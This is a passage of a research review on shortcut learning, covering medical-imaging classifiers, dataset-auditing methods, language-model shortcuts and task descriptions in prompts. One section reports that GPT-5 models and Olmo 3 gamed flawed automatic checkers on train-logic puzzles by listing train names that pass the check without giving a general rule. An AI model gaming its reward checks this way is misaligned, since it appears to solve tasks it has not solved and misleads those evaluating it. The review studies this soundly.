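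In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek recommend changing data collection so that every participating hospital supplies both positive and negative cases. Knowing which hospital an X-ray came from is then much less useful for predicting its label, especially if disease rates are similar across hospitals.

### Predicting the source of an image

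Researchers now commonly check images for available shortcuts by training a network to identify each image's source, as Zech and colleagues did. This check does not show whether a diagnostic model uses those shortcuts.

In 2026, researchers ran the check after failing to improve a breast-cancer classifier for a screening programme in Newfoundland and Labrador. With the programme's own mammograms, the classifier had an AUC of 0.737. Adding biopsy-confirmed cancers from two other collections lowered this to between 0.620 and 0.644. The researchers then found they could separate the datasets almost perfectly, even though they had processed all the images the same way. One likely explanation is that, because the added images all showed cancer, the classifier learned to treat the look of the other collections as a sign of cancer, which doesn't help it detect cancer within a single screening programme.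 The extra images may also have lowered performance just because they differed from the programme's own.

Sources can differ even within a hospital. A network distinguished Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency department X-rays with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients (41.1% versus 32.8%). Zech and colleagues later found that the departments used scanners from different manufacturers and that the emergency department's images had inverted colours.

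*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* takes a narrower approach, using networks that each detect one property, such as sharpness or contrast. If such a network can tell positive X-rays from negative ones, that property is a possible shortcut. The paper reports that sharpness and contrast both predicted the label in COVIDx, an early public COVID-19 dataset assembled by computer scientists. Neither predicted it in three datasets curated by medical professionals, though those datasets could still contain other shortcuts.

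### Auditing the data before training

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration have extended source prediction to any attribute recorded with a dataset. Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, describe a tool called G-AUDIT that gives each attribute two scores. Utility measures how much an attribute $A$, such as the year of an image, reduces uncertainty about the label $Y$:

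$$I(A;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid A).$$

Detectability measures how well a network can predict the attribute from the image. The tool uses cross-validation to get a prediction for every image. If the disease changes the image, the network might detect an attribute only by detecting the disease. To limit this, the tool can train a separate network for each label.

The table gives some of the results for 25,331 images of skin lesions, where the task is to tell malignant lesions from benign ones.

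| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of image | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Patient's sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

Year and image height are the most likely shortcuts because they score highly on both detectability and utility. The researchers had resized every image to the same dimensions, so the network must have inferred the original height from other traces, perhaps of the camera or clinic. Skin colour is fairly detectable but has no utility here, because it would not help a model predict the label.

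To estimate the possible damage, Drenkow and colleagues added an artificial mark that predicted malignancy about as well as these attributes did, then reversed the link between the mark and malignancy at test time. AUC fell by about 0.2. This drop is a rough upper limit, because the mark was always easy to detect and real links seldom reverse completely.

G-AUDIT covers only attributes that somebody has recorded. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* describes a skin-cancer model that produced 40% more false positives when clinicians had drawn on the skin. G-AUDIT could detect such a cue only if the dataset included a record of the markings or of something closely related to them, such as the clinic.

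### Targets that an image should not reveal

A related test is to train a network to predict something that has no medical connection with the image. In *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research*, Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) used knee X-rays to predict whether patients avoided refried beans or beer, and obtained an AUC of 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer.

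Neural networks predicted from knee X-rays whether people ate beans, although beans are not thought to leave a mark on the knee. The networks relied on patterns such as differences between clinics and X-ray machines, which could help them predict diet if diets also differ between clinics. Removing one cue did little to stop this, according to Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, because the networks learned another that they had previously ignored.

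The experiment provides a baseline for judging more plausible claims. If a network can predict beer drinking from knee X-rays with an AUC of 0.73, a similar score for a newly proposed sign of disease is weak evidence that the sign exists. But an implausible target may still be indirectly linked to anatomy. Beer drinking could be related to age, sex or weight, which may affect how a knee looks on an X-ray.

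Hill and colleagues trained new networks for the implausible targets, so their test concerns what the images contain. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, tests an existing predictor instead. Suppose a tool is meant to diagnose depression, but might really be detecting chronic pain, which often accompanies it. Coston's framework compares how well the tool's scores predict the two conditions. If $L_{\text{depression}}$ and $L_{\text{pain}}$ are its prediction losses, the tool should satisfy

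$$E[L_{\text{pain}}] > E[L_{\text{depression}}].$$

The framework first recalibrates the scores for each outcome, so that a difference in how common the conditions are does not decide the result. It then tests the hypothesis that the tool predicts depression no better than pain. Rejecting this hypothesis is evidence that the tool predicts depression better, but failing to reject it is inconclusive, since there may be too little data. In a university admissions example, Coston could show that an algorithm predicted its intended outcome better than it predicted gender, but could not show the same for race.

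A tool can pass this test and still use a shortcut, because the test is relative. It could rely partly on signs of pain and still predict depression better.

### Failures hidden by a good average

External validation usually gives one score for all patients at the new hospital, which can hide a group for whom the model works badly. *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* (Jarvis, 2026) describes OODSelect, a method that Olawale Salaudeen and colleagues at MIT developed to find such groups. They trained thousands of models on data from one setting and ranked them by accuracy there. They then searched data from a second setting for examples that the highest-ranked models tended to get wrong.

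Models can keep roughly the same average ranking in a new setting, as researchers have often assumed, but rank differently for many patients. The MIT team found that the best model on average could be the worst for between 6% and 75% of the new data. With chest X-rays, models that were better overall did worse on patients with pleural conditions (those affecting the lining of the lungs) or an enlarged central chest.

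Because OODSelect chooses examples on which good models fail, some of its selections could be coincidences or difficult cases. The researchers tried to separate out the difficult ones. A selected group is also more convincing if it corresponds to a recognisable condition, as these two do. Even then, the group only shows where to look for a shortcut, and researchers have to identify the cue.

Comparing groups of patients can make a model appear less accurate for older patients because more of them have a disease that is hard to see. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) controls for this by giving every demographic group the same mix of findings and labels. It also repeats its main test on X-rays in which a radiologist outlined each collapsed lung, since labels extracted from written reports can be wrong.

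### When the cue is also medical information

Shortcuts can be hard to identify in medical data because attributes such as a patient's age often affect the chance of disease, whereas a cow's background has no bearing on its species. Drenkow and colleagues found a similar difficulty in intensive-care records, where their tool could easily detect ventilator use, among other attributes. Patients on ventilators are usually sicker, so it is reasonable for a model that predicts deaths to use this information. Drenkow and colleagues accept that only someone with medical expertise can decide whether a high-scoring attribute is a flaw or a legitimate feature.

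In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) vary how much information about age a model encodes. They count the use of age as a shortcut if it makes performance less equal between patients without considerably improving it overall. This definition is narrower than the usual one because it allows a model to use age when doing so improves diagnosis.

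Their test works as follows:

1. Train a network to detect a condition, with a second output that predicts the patient's age from the same internal features.
2. Vary the influence of the age output on training. A positive setting makes the features carry more information about age, and a negative one removes some of it.
3. Freeze the features and train a probe to predict age from them.
4. Measure how much the network's error rates change with age.
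5. Repeat this for 25 settings and five random seeds, then check whether networks that encode more age information also perform less equally.

They tested this on effusion, or fluid around the lungs, using the NIH X-rays. They also removed some training examples to widen or close the age gap between patients with and without effusion. In the table, a positive correlation means that performance tended to be less equal when there was more age information.

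| Training data | Difference in average age | Average AUC | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | 0.882 | 0.22 |
| Age gap widened | 11.2 years | 0.901 | 0.67 |
| Ages balanced | about zero | 0.883 | −0.12 (not significant) |

The test worked as intended, showing a strong correlation when the researchers had strengthened the shortcut and none when they had removed it. Probing the networks for age would not have distinguished these cases. Among networks that encoded age about equally well, performance changed by an average of 47% per decade of age when the researchers had widened the age gap, but by only 1.6% when they had balanced the ages.

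Brown and colleagues found a correlation of 0.47 between race information and unequal performance in networks that detected enlarged hearts. Some of the fairer networks were as accurate as the original, so reliance on race could apparently be reduced without losing accuracy. For effusion in the original data, however, removing age information made performance slightly more equal but lowered overall accuracy. Researchers can use the test to find this trade-off, but not to decide how much accuracy is worth giving up.

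Patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than those with other skin conditions, and the model was much less likely to recognise acne in older people. Yet changing the amount of age information had no statistically significant effect on this inequality. The researchers suggest other possible causes, such as acne looking different in older patients or the training data containing too few older patients with acne. However, the correlation for acne was 0.18, only slightly below the 0.22 that they took as evidence of a shortcut for effusion, so the acne model may have a small shortcut that the test could not confirm.

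## Do large pretrained models still learn shortcuts?

Many of the models described so far learned one task from one dataset. Large language models are first pre-trained on a vast range of text, which could protect them from learning shortcuts in two ways. First, varied text contains exceptions to most patterns. Second, a model that learns to predict this text has to represent some grammar and meaning, which may make the intended feature of a later task easier to extract. Lovering and colleagues found that models needed fewer counterexamples when that feature was easier to extract.

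Web text also contains spurious correlations. Wang and colleagues note that certain names tend to appear with certain regions or professions in large text collections. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) reports that language models rely on links between a sentence's grammatical pattern and its subject area, and do worse when the pattern appears in a different one. Its results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 are tentative, because the researchers could not confirm that either model had trained on the relevant dataset.

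### Learning from a few exceptions

Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, asked why pre-trained models did better on challenge sets. They fine-tuned models on MultiNLI and tested them on HANS, where relying on word overlap often gives the wrong answer. They also fine-tuned models on QQP, a dataset for recognising questions with the same meaning, and tested them on PAWS, whose pairs share nearly all their words but often differ in meaning. For example, one question asks whether all dogs are smart or some are dumb, and the other swaps "smart" and "dumb". Random guessing scores 50% on either challenge set.

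| Model | Pre-training text | MultiNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, not pre-trained | none | 67.9% | 49.9% | 83.0% | 40.6% |
| BERT base | 16 GB | 84.5% | 62.5% | 90.8% | 36.1% |
| BERT large | 16 GB | 86.2% | 71.4% | 91.3% | 40.1% |
| RoBERTa base | 160 GB | 87.4% | 74.1% | 91.5% | 42.6% |
| RoBERTa large | 160 GB | 89.1% | 77.1% | 89.0% | 39.5% |

Pre-training helped on HANS, and larger models with more pre-training text did better still. It made little difference on PAWS.

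Tu and colleagues traced the HANS gains to exceptions to the overlap shortcut in the fine-tuning data. They counted 727 MultiNLI examples in which every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise but the premise does not entail it. (McCoy and colleagues had counted 261, perhaps because they matched words differently.) Tu and colleagues then removed the non-entailment examples with the most word overlap. After they removed 6.4% of the training data this way, most of the pre-trained models scored close to chance on HANS. Removing the same number of random examples had no such effect. Pre-training had therefore made the models much better at learning from exceptions to the shortcut, but not generally resistant to it.

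Some counterexamples are harder to learn from than others. When the researchers trained models directly on about 12,000 challenge examples, accuracy quickly reached 100% on HANS but only about 90% on PAWS, which has longer and more complex sentences. QQP has just 247 counterexamples like those in PAWS, which is probably too few for models to learn from.

Exceptions to the shortcut also take longer to learn. BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI levelled off after about three passes through the data, while its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. A developer who stopped training when MultiNLI accuracy levelled off would get a model that relied more on the shortcut than one trained for longer.

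### Cues planted in a prompt

A large language model can also pick up a task without further training, through in-context learning. The prompt contains a few solved examples, such as film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative", and the model infers from them how to label a new review. Its parameters don't change, so the training dynamics that favour shortcuts during fine-tuning have no direct effect.

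In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) planted shortcuts in such prompts. They gave six models from the GPT-2 and OPT families four examples each. Every example with one of the labels ended in a cue, either a common word or the sentence "This is a shortcut." They then put the same cue at the end of test examples with the other label. The table gives results for SST2, a set of film reviews.

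| Model | Accuracy with ordinary prompts | Loss with word cue | Loss with sentence cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 base | 50.2% | 0.2 points | 4.1 points |
| GPT-2 large | 63.3% | 51.1 points | 48.1 points |
| OPT, 1.3 billion parameters | 90.1% | 5.8 points | 21.8 points |
| OPT, 2.7 billion | 86.1% | 0.8 points | 27.4 points |
| OPT, 6.7 billion | 93.5% | 8.5 points | 23.6 points |
| OPT, 13 billion | 96.0% | 20.6 points | 33.7 points |

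The large losses in accuracy came when the prompt and the test examples contained the same cue. Putting a cue in only one of them usually changed accuracy by less than five points, so garbled text alone does not explain the large losses.

Tang and colleagues conclude that larger models are more likely to use shortcuts. This fits their results on film reviews fairly well, although the smallest GPT-2 model lost little on SST2, a film-review dataset, because it was only guessing to begin with. On product reviews, the largest OPT model lost 34.6 points when the sentence cue was used, while the smaller ones lost between 49 and 59. Larger OPT models also lost less when the task was to extract a director's name. A larger model may be better at noticing any pattern in a prompt, and here both the cue and the sentiment matched the label in every example.

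### Shortcut Suite

A broader test followed a year later, on eight models from 2023. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, assembled Shortcut Suite, which covers six kinds of cue. Three are the HANS shortcuts: lexical overlap, subsequence and constituent. For the other three, the researchers altered ordinary MultiNLI examples in ways that should leave the label unchanged:

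- **Negation:** they added an irrelevant truth, such as "and green is not red", to the hypothesis.
- **Position:** they repeated a phrase such as "red is red" five times at the start or end of a sentence.
- **Style:** they rewrote the premise in the style of the Bible.

The table gives the models' accuracy when answering directly and when prompted to reason step by step. The three HANS rows cover only examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. These examples have two possible labels, while those in the other rows have three, so the HANS scores are not directly comparable with the rest.

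| Test | GPT-4: direct / step by step | Gemini-Pro: direct / step by step | Llama 2 13B: direct / step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MultiNLI | 85.6% / 81.3% | 76.2% / 72.7% | 54.3% / 56.3% |
| Lexical overlap | 100.0% / 100.0% | 97.7% / 94.6% | 42.2% / 74.6% |
| Subsequence | 73.5% / 61.3% | 48.6% / 56.3% | 6.0% / 56.8% |
| Constituent | 80.0% / 94.0% | 47.2% / 58.9% | 0.8% / 41.7% |
| Negation | 54.3% / 58.3% | 53.1% / 65.2% | 54.6% / 49.2% |
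| Position | 67.4% / 75.2% | 56.2% / 58.2% | 55.4% / 52.0% |
| Style | 70.0% / 69.3% | 62.5% / 60.0% | 53.8% / 48.8% |

GPT-4 made no errors on the lexical overlap test, which BERT had failed, but its score fell by 31 points when the hypothesis contained an irrelevant negation. It answered "contradiction" more often on these examples, which suggests that it was using the negation shortcut. Distraction by irrelevant text probably explains some of the drop, since the position phrases contain no negation and still lowered its score by 18 points.

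Step-by-step reasoning often helped, most of all with Llama 2, but it lowered GPT-4's accuracy on subsequence examples by 12 points. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek R1 also made larger errors on a grade-prediction task with spurious features when made to reason for longer. Results were mixed when the models chose how long to reason. Models can also learn shortcuts from the written reasoning in their training data. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes training models on reasoning in which an incidental cue, such as whether the answer fell at an odd or even position, agreed with the answer. When the researchers broke that link, the models usually followed the cue.

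Yuan and colleagues also report that larger models rely more on shortcuts, but this depended on the prompt. With three examples in the prompt, Llama 2's accuracy on lexical overlap was 75.3% at 7 billion parameters, 48.5% at 13 billion and 3.6% at 70 billion. Without the examples, the smallest and largest versions scored about the same (40.0% and 40.7%).

### Newer models and harder questions

These results come from older models, and nobody appears to have published a rerun of Shortcut Suite on the models of 2026. Newer tests cover related failures, such as frontier models answering questions about images they had not been shown.

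One possible shortcut is to recall a fact instead of reading it. Wang and Liu (2026), in *The Table Says Otherwise*, created 214 questions about a football database, then made a second version of the database with some facts changed, including players' nationalities and countries' capitals. In the prompt, they told models to use only the database tables. Each question had the same wording and required the same steps in both versions. The table gives accuracy with the original and altered facts.

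| Model | One-table lookup: original / altered | Several tables: original / altered | Several tables and dates or comparisons: original / altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 98.4% / 100.0% | 94.9% / 88.6% | 94.6% / 89.2% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 100.0% / 100.0% | 94.9% / 84.8% | 77.0% / 58.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 98.4% / 96.7% | 89.9% / 69.6% | 66.2% / 55.4% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 80.3% / 65.6% | 63.3% / 34.2% | 43.2% / 35.1% |
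| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 73.8% / 57.4% | 30.4% / 16.5% | 29.7% / 28.4% |

A more accurate model does not necessarily rely less on a shortcut. On the hardest questions, Qwen3.5-9B was far more accurate than Qwen3.5-2B with both versions of the facts, but the gap between its two scores was slightly larger (10.8 points, against 8.1). On the questions of middle difficulty, the larger model was more accurate and had a smaller gap.

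A model can also have a small gap despite relying on shortcuts. GPT-5.4-Mini had no gap on simple lookups because they were easy enough for it to answer every one correctly, but it had a gap of 18.9 points on the hardest questions. Llama-3.2-3B had almost no gap on the hardest questions because it could rarely answer them. The gap is therefore most informative when a model does well on the ordinary examples and the altered ones are hard enough that it could fail.

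The evidence suggests that recall caused the gaps but does not prove it. Wang and Liu read the models' explanations and found that many cited real-world facts, but they did not count how often a wrong answer matched the original database. GPT-5.4-Mini's largest gap is only 14 questions out of 74. Neither GPT-5.4-Mini nor Flash-Lite is its developer's strongest model.

Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, tested stronger models on difficult science and mathematics problems. They looked for correct answers that a model had reached by guessing, numerical search or extrapolation from a few cases, instead of the derivation the problem called for. A panel of language models flagged 8.2% of correct answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, 21.0% from GPT-5.5, 23.7% from Claude Opus 4.8 and 44.1% from GPT-4.1, an older model included for comparison. Across all answers, right or wrong,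 the flagged share rose from 2.2% on easy problems to 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard question set.

Ren and colleagues call their figures lower bounds, because the panel missed 39% of the shortcuts that experts had identified in a sample. But it also flagged 17% of the solutions that experts considered sound. If $h$ is the true share of shortcuts, these error rates would give a flagged share of

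$$0.61h + 0.17(1-h),$$

which is larger than $h$ whenever $h$ is below about 30%. The low flag rate on easy problems suggests that false alarms are rarer there, but the figures for the better models could be too high.

The definition of a shortcut is also debatable here. In one flagged case, a model had to find six consecutive primes with a given product, and it searched near the product's sixth root until it found a match. A number has only one prime factorisation, so the match proves the answer is correct. The solution fails only if the task was meant to require a particular kind of reasoning. These shortcuts are also ways of solving problems, not incidental patterns in a dataset, so they do not show whether the models still rely on cues like negation.

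### Correlations in later training

After pre-training, developers train language models further to follow instructions and give better answers. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways of doing this. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate good answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it to favour the better answer in a pair. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) trains it on answers marked as good or bad.

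The researchers built nine datasets covering arithmetic, questions about documents, and instructions with constraints. In some, the good answers contained an unnecessary feature, such as a date, that the bad answers lacked. In others, the good answers covered an unusually narrow range, such as the numbers 1 to 5. The pattern affected either 10% or 90% of the examples. They trained 162 models in all, using three sizes of Llama.

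More spurious data often lowered accuracy, but in some arithmetic tests accuracy rose. DPO and KTO did better than supervised fine-tuning on arithmetic. Supervised fine-tuning did better on most of the document tasks, with accuracy of roughly 40% to 48%, against 30% to 34% for DPO and KTO. Those two methods may have done worse there because they contrast good answers with bad ones, so a date that appears only in the good ones becomes a sign of quality.

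The experiment had no condition without spurious data, so it can't show how much damage the first 10% did. Accuracy is also an indirect measure of this kind of shortcut, because a model that puts a needless date in every answer has learned the cue even if its answers remain correct.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, measured the unwanted behaviour itself. They used reinforcement learning to train the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 500 factual questions and 500 mathematics problems. The model could search the web or run Python code. In each run, they added one irrelevant cue to all the factual questions, for which searching is useful. They then tested the model on mathematics problems with and without the cue. The table gives the search rates for DeepMath, the source of the mathematics problems used in training, and GSM8K, a set of school-level problems.

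| Cue in training | DeepMath: with cue / without | GSM8K: with cue / without |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to put the answer between tags | 23.4% / 1.7% | 9.5% / 0.0% |
| Label resembling a web index entry | 22.6% / 2.7% | 40.1% / 0.9% |
| The tag "REFERENCE" | 9.5% / 1.8% | 21.3% / 1.2% |
| None (answer-tag instruction added only at test) | 3.9% / 2.4% | 1.9% / 0.1% |

The web index label raised needless searching on GSM8K by 39.2 percentage points. Code-related cues on the mathematics problems had no comparable effect on the use of Python for factual questions. Yang and colleagues suggest that a shortcut forms only once a model has learned to use the tool well, since accuracy rose from about 45% to 75% on the factual questions during training but hardly changed on the mathematics. The cue's meaning also mattered, as needless searches rose by at most 3.5 points when they put code-related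 cues on the factual questions.

For the model to learn the shortcut, the cue also had to be strongly linked to factual questions in training. With the answer-tag cue, needless searches on DeepMath rose by 21.7 points when all training questions with the cue were factual, and by 11.7 points when 80% were. They did not rise when 70% were. The exact threshold is uncertain because the researchers trained one small model, once per condition.

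Yang and colleagues subtracted 0.5 from the reward for each tool call that another language model judged unnecessary. Needless searches fell to almost zero, and accuracy on the mathematics problems held up. But a model that had stopped searching altogether would also do well on that test, so it matters whether the model still searched when it needed facts.

### When the reward itself is wrong

Reinforcement learning can also go wrong when the program that assigns the reward accepts bad answers. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues studied this in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026), using logic puzzles about trains. A model sees descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and has to find a general rule, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". A simple checker tests only whether the rule gives each train the right direction, so a model can pass by listing the eastbound trains by name.

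To detect answers that list names instead of giving a general rule, the researchers renamed the trains and cars and checked the same answer again. A general rule still works after the renaming, but a list of names fails. GPT-5 models and Olmo 3, which were trained with rewards from automatic checkers, sometimes gave lists. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral never did. GPT-5-mini gave no lists at its low reasoning setting, 32 at medium and 84 at high.

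Those models differ in many ways besides their training, so Helff and colleagues also trained two copies of one model, one with the simple checker and one with a checker that renamed the objects. Only the copy trained with the simple checker increasingly gave answers that failed after renaming. This is good evidence that the flawed reward caused the behaviour, though only for one kind of puzzle.

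Exploiting a flawed reward and learning a shortcut from labelled data cause failures at different times. A classifier that uses grass to recognise cows is right on most of its training pictures and fails when the background changes. The list of trains is already a bad answer during training, but the checker accepts it. More varied pictures could correct the classifier, while the puzzles need a stricter checker. In both cases, the training signal does not favour the intended behaviour over an easier alternative.

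Reinforcement learning can produce either problem. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) describes experiments with both. In one, the correct answer to each mathematics question matched the question's index number. A model that copied the number answered correctly in training, so the problem was in the data. The needless searches in Yang and colleagues' experiment also began with a correlation in the data, but a reward based only on the final answer did little to discourage them.

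## Does describing the task in a prompt reduce reliance on shortcuts?

A prompt can state which rule a model should follow when the labelled examples fit both the intended rule and a shortcut. For example, hundreds of photographs of cows on grass are consistent with labelling either the animal or the grass, and the instruction "Name the animal, whatever it is standing on" specifies the animal. The evidence here comes from models whose weights stay fixed. Training on labelled data after adding a description raises separate problems.

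### The case for descriptions

Efrat and Levy argue in *The Turking Test* (2020) that instructions are strictly more expressive than examples. An instruction can include examples and can also rule things out. For example, the instructions for NewsQA, a dataset of questions about news articles, prohibited workers from writing "why" questions. Examples could only hint at this rule by omitting such questions, which a reader might take for coincidence.

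Describing the task is especially useful in a prompt, which usually has room for only a few examples. Suppose 95% of animal photographs show the animal against its usual background. A random sample of 16 photographs then has a 44% chance ($0.95^{16}$) of containing no exceptions, and so no evidence against classifying animals by the background.

Bayes' rule shows how a description and an example should combine:

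$$\frac{P(\text{intended} \mid \text{example})}{P(\text{shortcut} \mid \text{example})} = \frac{P(\text{intended})}{P(\text{shortcut})} \times \frac{P(\text{example} \mid \text{intended})}{P(\text{example} \mid \text{shortcut})}.$$

Suppose a task description makes the odds 9 to 1 in favour of the intended rule over the shortcut, and 5% of labels are wrong whichever rule is true. A picture of a cow on grass labelled "cow" fits both rules equally well, so it multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.95, or 1. The odds would still be 9 to 1 after a hundred such pictures.

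A cow on sand labelled "camel" fits only the shortcut. It multiplies the odds in favour of the intended rule by 0.05/0.95, or 1/19, so they fall from 9:1 to 9:19, and the rule's probability falls from 90% to 32%. Without the description, the odds would have started even and fallen to 1:19, a probability of about 5%. A description therefore helps most when the examples are ambiguous, and one mislabelled exception can outweigh it unless the description raises the starting odds above 19:1.

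Early language models could barely use a task description at all. Efrat and Levy tested the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 on instructions based on those given to crowd workers. Only 0.4% of its attempts to write a set of SNLI hypotheses were valid, and some of its answers copied the sample sentence. When asked for the word at a given position in a sentence, GPT-2 was right 2.0% of the time, while always answering "the" would have scored 6.4%. In a sample of its NewsQA outputs, 49% contained at least one question of a kind prohibited in the instructions.

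These results are now mainly of historical interest, because GPT-2 was trained only to continue text and developers have since trained models to follow instructions.

### What a description can say

A prompt can address a shortcut in several ways, which require different knowledge from the person writing it.

| Kind of description | Example for the cow and camel classifier | What the writer must know |
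|---|---|---|
| Naming the task | "Say which animal is in the picture." | What the model should do |
| Warning about shortcuts in general | "Some things in the picture may be misleading." | That there may be a shortcut |
| Naming the particular cue | "Ignore the ground the animal is standing on." | What the shortcut is |

Most experiments test prompts that name the task. They must first show that a model responds to the meaning of the words and not just to the presence of a prompt.

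### Do models use the meaning of a prompt?

Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, compared sensible instructions with misleading and irrelevant ones on natural language inference (NLI). Many of their experiments involved further training, but they also tested models with fixed weights. One of these was T0++, which had been trained on many tasks written as instructions, but not on NLI.

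T0++ scored 78% when the question was "Are we justified in saying" the second sentence, and the same when the question was whether the text was grammatically correct. All the sentences were grammatical, so a model that answered the grammar question literally would have scored only 52.7%. T0++ still scored 72% with an irrelevant remark about Middle English between the sentences.

On average, though, T0++ did significantly better with sensible instructions than with any other kind, so it did not ignore them. GPT-3 was less sensitive to the instructions. With 16 solved examples in the prompt, it did about equally well with sensible, misleading and irrelevant instructions, and worse only when there was no text besides the two sentences and their labels.

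Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022), in *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, point out that such tests use established tasks with little ambiguity. A model that recognises a familiar kind of question may not need the instruction. They built AmbiBench, a test in which only the instruction can settle what the task is.

Each prompt contains two labelled sentences that differ in two features. "The hawk is in the canyon" might be labelled X and "The director is in the museum" Y, so X could stand for an animal or for an outdoor location. The model then has to label "The hiker is in the meadow", which is Y under the first rule and X under the second. One version of the instruction names the feature, and the other replaces it with "[category withheld]".

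When the prompt didn't name the feature, people and the better models were right about half the time, as expected. The exception was negation, where people got every question right, apparently because negation stood out to them as the likely rule. When the prompt did name the feature, people made no errors on five of the six tasks. Two large GPT-3 models trained on human feedback, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, came close to human accuracy. Models of the same size without that training did poorly, and so did smaller models with it.

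This is better evidence that models can use a description, because the two versions of the prompt differ only in whether they name the feature. But the features were simple and, by design, neither was easier to use than the other, whereas a real shortcut is often easier to use than the intended feature.

Describing the task also helps only if the description resolves what the examples leave ambiguous. In a more realistic test, Tamkin and colleagues asked text-davinci-002 to write commands that create online storage for named people. Both examples used Japanese names and a storage region in Japan, and the instruction did not specify a region. For new people, the model sometimes kept the Japanese region and sometimes chose another. It chose another far more often for White American names than for Indian or Greek ones. Adding one example with a name of the same origin made it keep the region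 almost every time. An explicit sentence about the region would address the same ambiguity, though they did not report testing one.

### Improvement without a task description

Adding a task description to a prompt may raise a model's score for reasons other than the description's meaning. In *Spurious Prompts* (2026), Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues searched for prompts that improve a model's accuracy without mentioning the task. A language model wrote candidate prompts about things like tone, ritual or persona, and a filter rejected any with words related to the task. The researchers tested the remaining prompts on questions with known answers, asked for variations on the best ones, and repeated the process.

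Averaged over seven benchmarks, the unrelated prompts gave higher accuracy than PromptWizard, a program that optimises prompts for a particular task, for three of the four models tested. They were nearly as good for the fourth. For the largest model, Qwen3.5-27B, average accuracy was 73.2% with unrelated prompts and 68.0% with PromptWizard.

This does not make task descriptions useless, because the models could still see from the questions what to work out. Some of the gain may have come from changes in how the models set out their answers. With one standard prompt, Qwen3.5-27B scored only 54% on the school-level mathematics problems in GSM8K, probably for some reason other than poor arithmetic. Still, the experiment shows why a test of descriptions needs a control. AmbiBench has one built in, because a model could not learn which feature to use from a prompt that only improved its general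 performance.

### Steering a model between two features

In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) used the same kind of control with ordinary datasets and known shortcuts. Each prompt had 16 examples in which two features predicted the label equally well. One was the dataset's standard task, such as entailment, and the other was a shortcut such as word overlap, length or topic. They tested the model on inputs where the two features predicted different labels, so a score of 50% means no overall preference for either feature.

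They then added an instruction that named the feature to use. For comparison, they left out the instruction and changed half the examples so that the two features disagreed and the label followed the chosen one. The table gives the average share of answers that followed the chosen feature, for the original GPT-3 and for text-davinci-002, which was trained to follow instructions.

| Prompt | GPT-3, standard task | GPT-3, other feature | text-davinci-002, standard task | text-davinci-002, other feature |
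|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous examples only | 39.5% | 46.9% | 59.1% | 30.5% |
| Instruction added | 41.1% | 44.5% | 71.3% | 54.7% |
| Half the examples made unambiguous | 52.4% | 65.5% | 68.5% | 51.6% |

(The columns for the standard task leave out sentiment, which both models already preferred strongly.)

An instruction hardly affected GPT-3, but it helped text-davinci-002 slightly more than eight unambiguous examples did. For the standard task, the case most relevant to shortcuts, naming the intended task raised the share of answers that followed it by 12 points, but nearly three in ten answers still followed the other feature.

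The effect also depended on which feature the instruction named. On MultiNLI, text-davinci-002 readily classified texts by topic when instructed to, and an instruction to use negation raised its use of that feature from 34.7% to 63.4%. But an instruction to use word overlap slightly lowered its use of overlap, from 39.2% to 35.4%. In the sentiment tests, neither instructions nor unambiguous examples could make the model rely on punctuation instead of sentiment. A model's existing biases can therefore override a description, which helps when they favour the intended feature but hurts when they favour the shortcut.

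### How many examples is a description worth?

*Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (Nguyen, Jiang and Kong, November 2026) measures the value of a task description as the number of extra examples a model would need to make equally accurate predictions without it.

Their mathematical model is a rule with $d$ unknown numbers, which combine $d$ inputs into one output. Each example gives a set of random inputs and the resulting output, with some noise. The description offers a guess at each unknown number, and its precision is $c = 1/\tau^2$, where $\tau$ is the typical size of the guess's error. With no examples, the best prediction from the description has an average squared error of $d/c$. With $t$ examples and no description, and almost no prior knowledge of the task, the error is $d/(t-d-1)$. Setting the two equal gives

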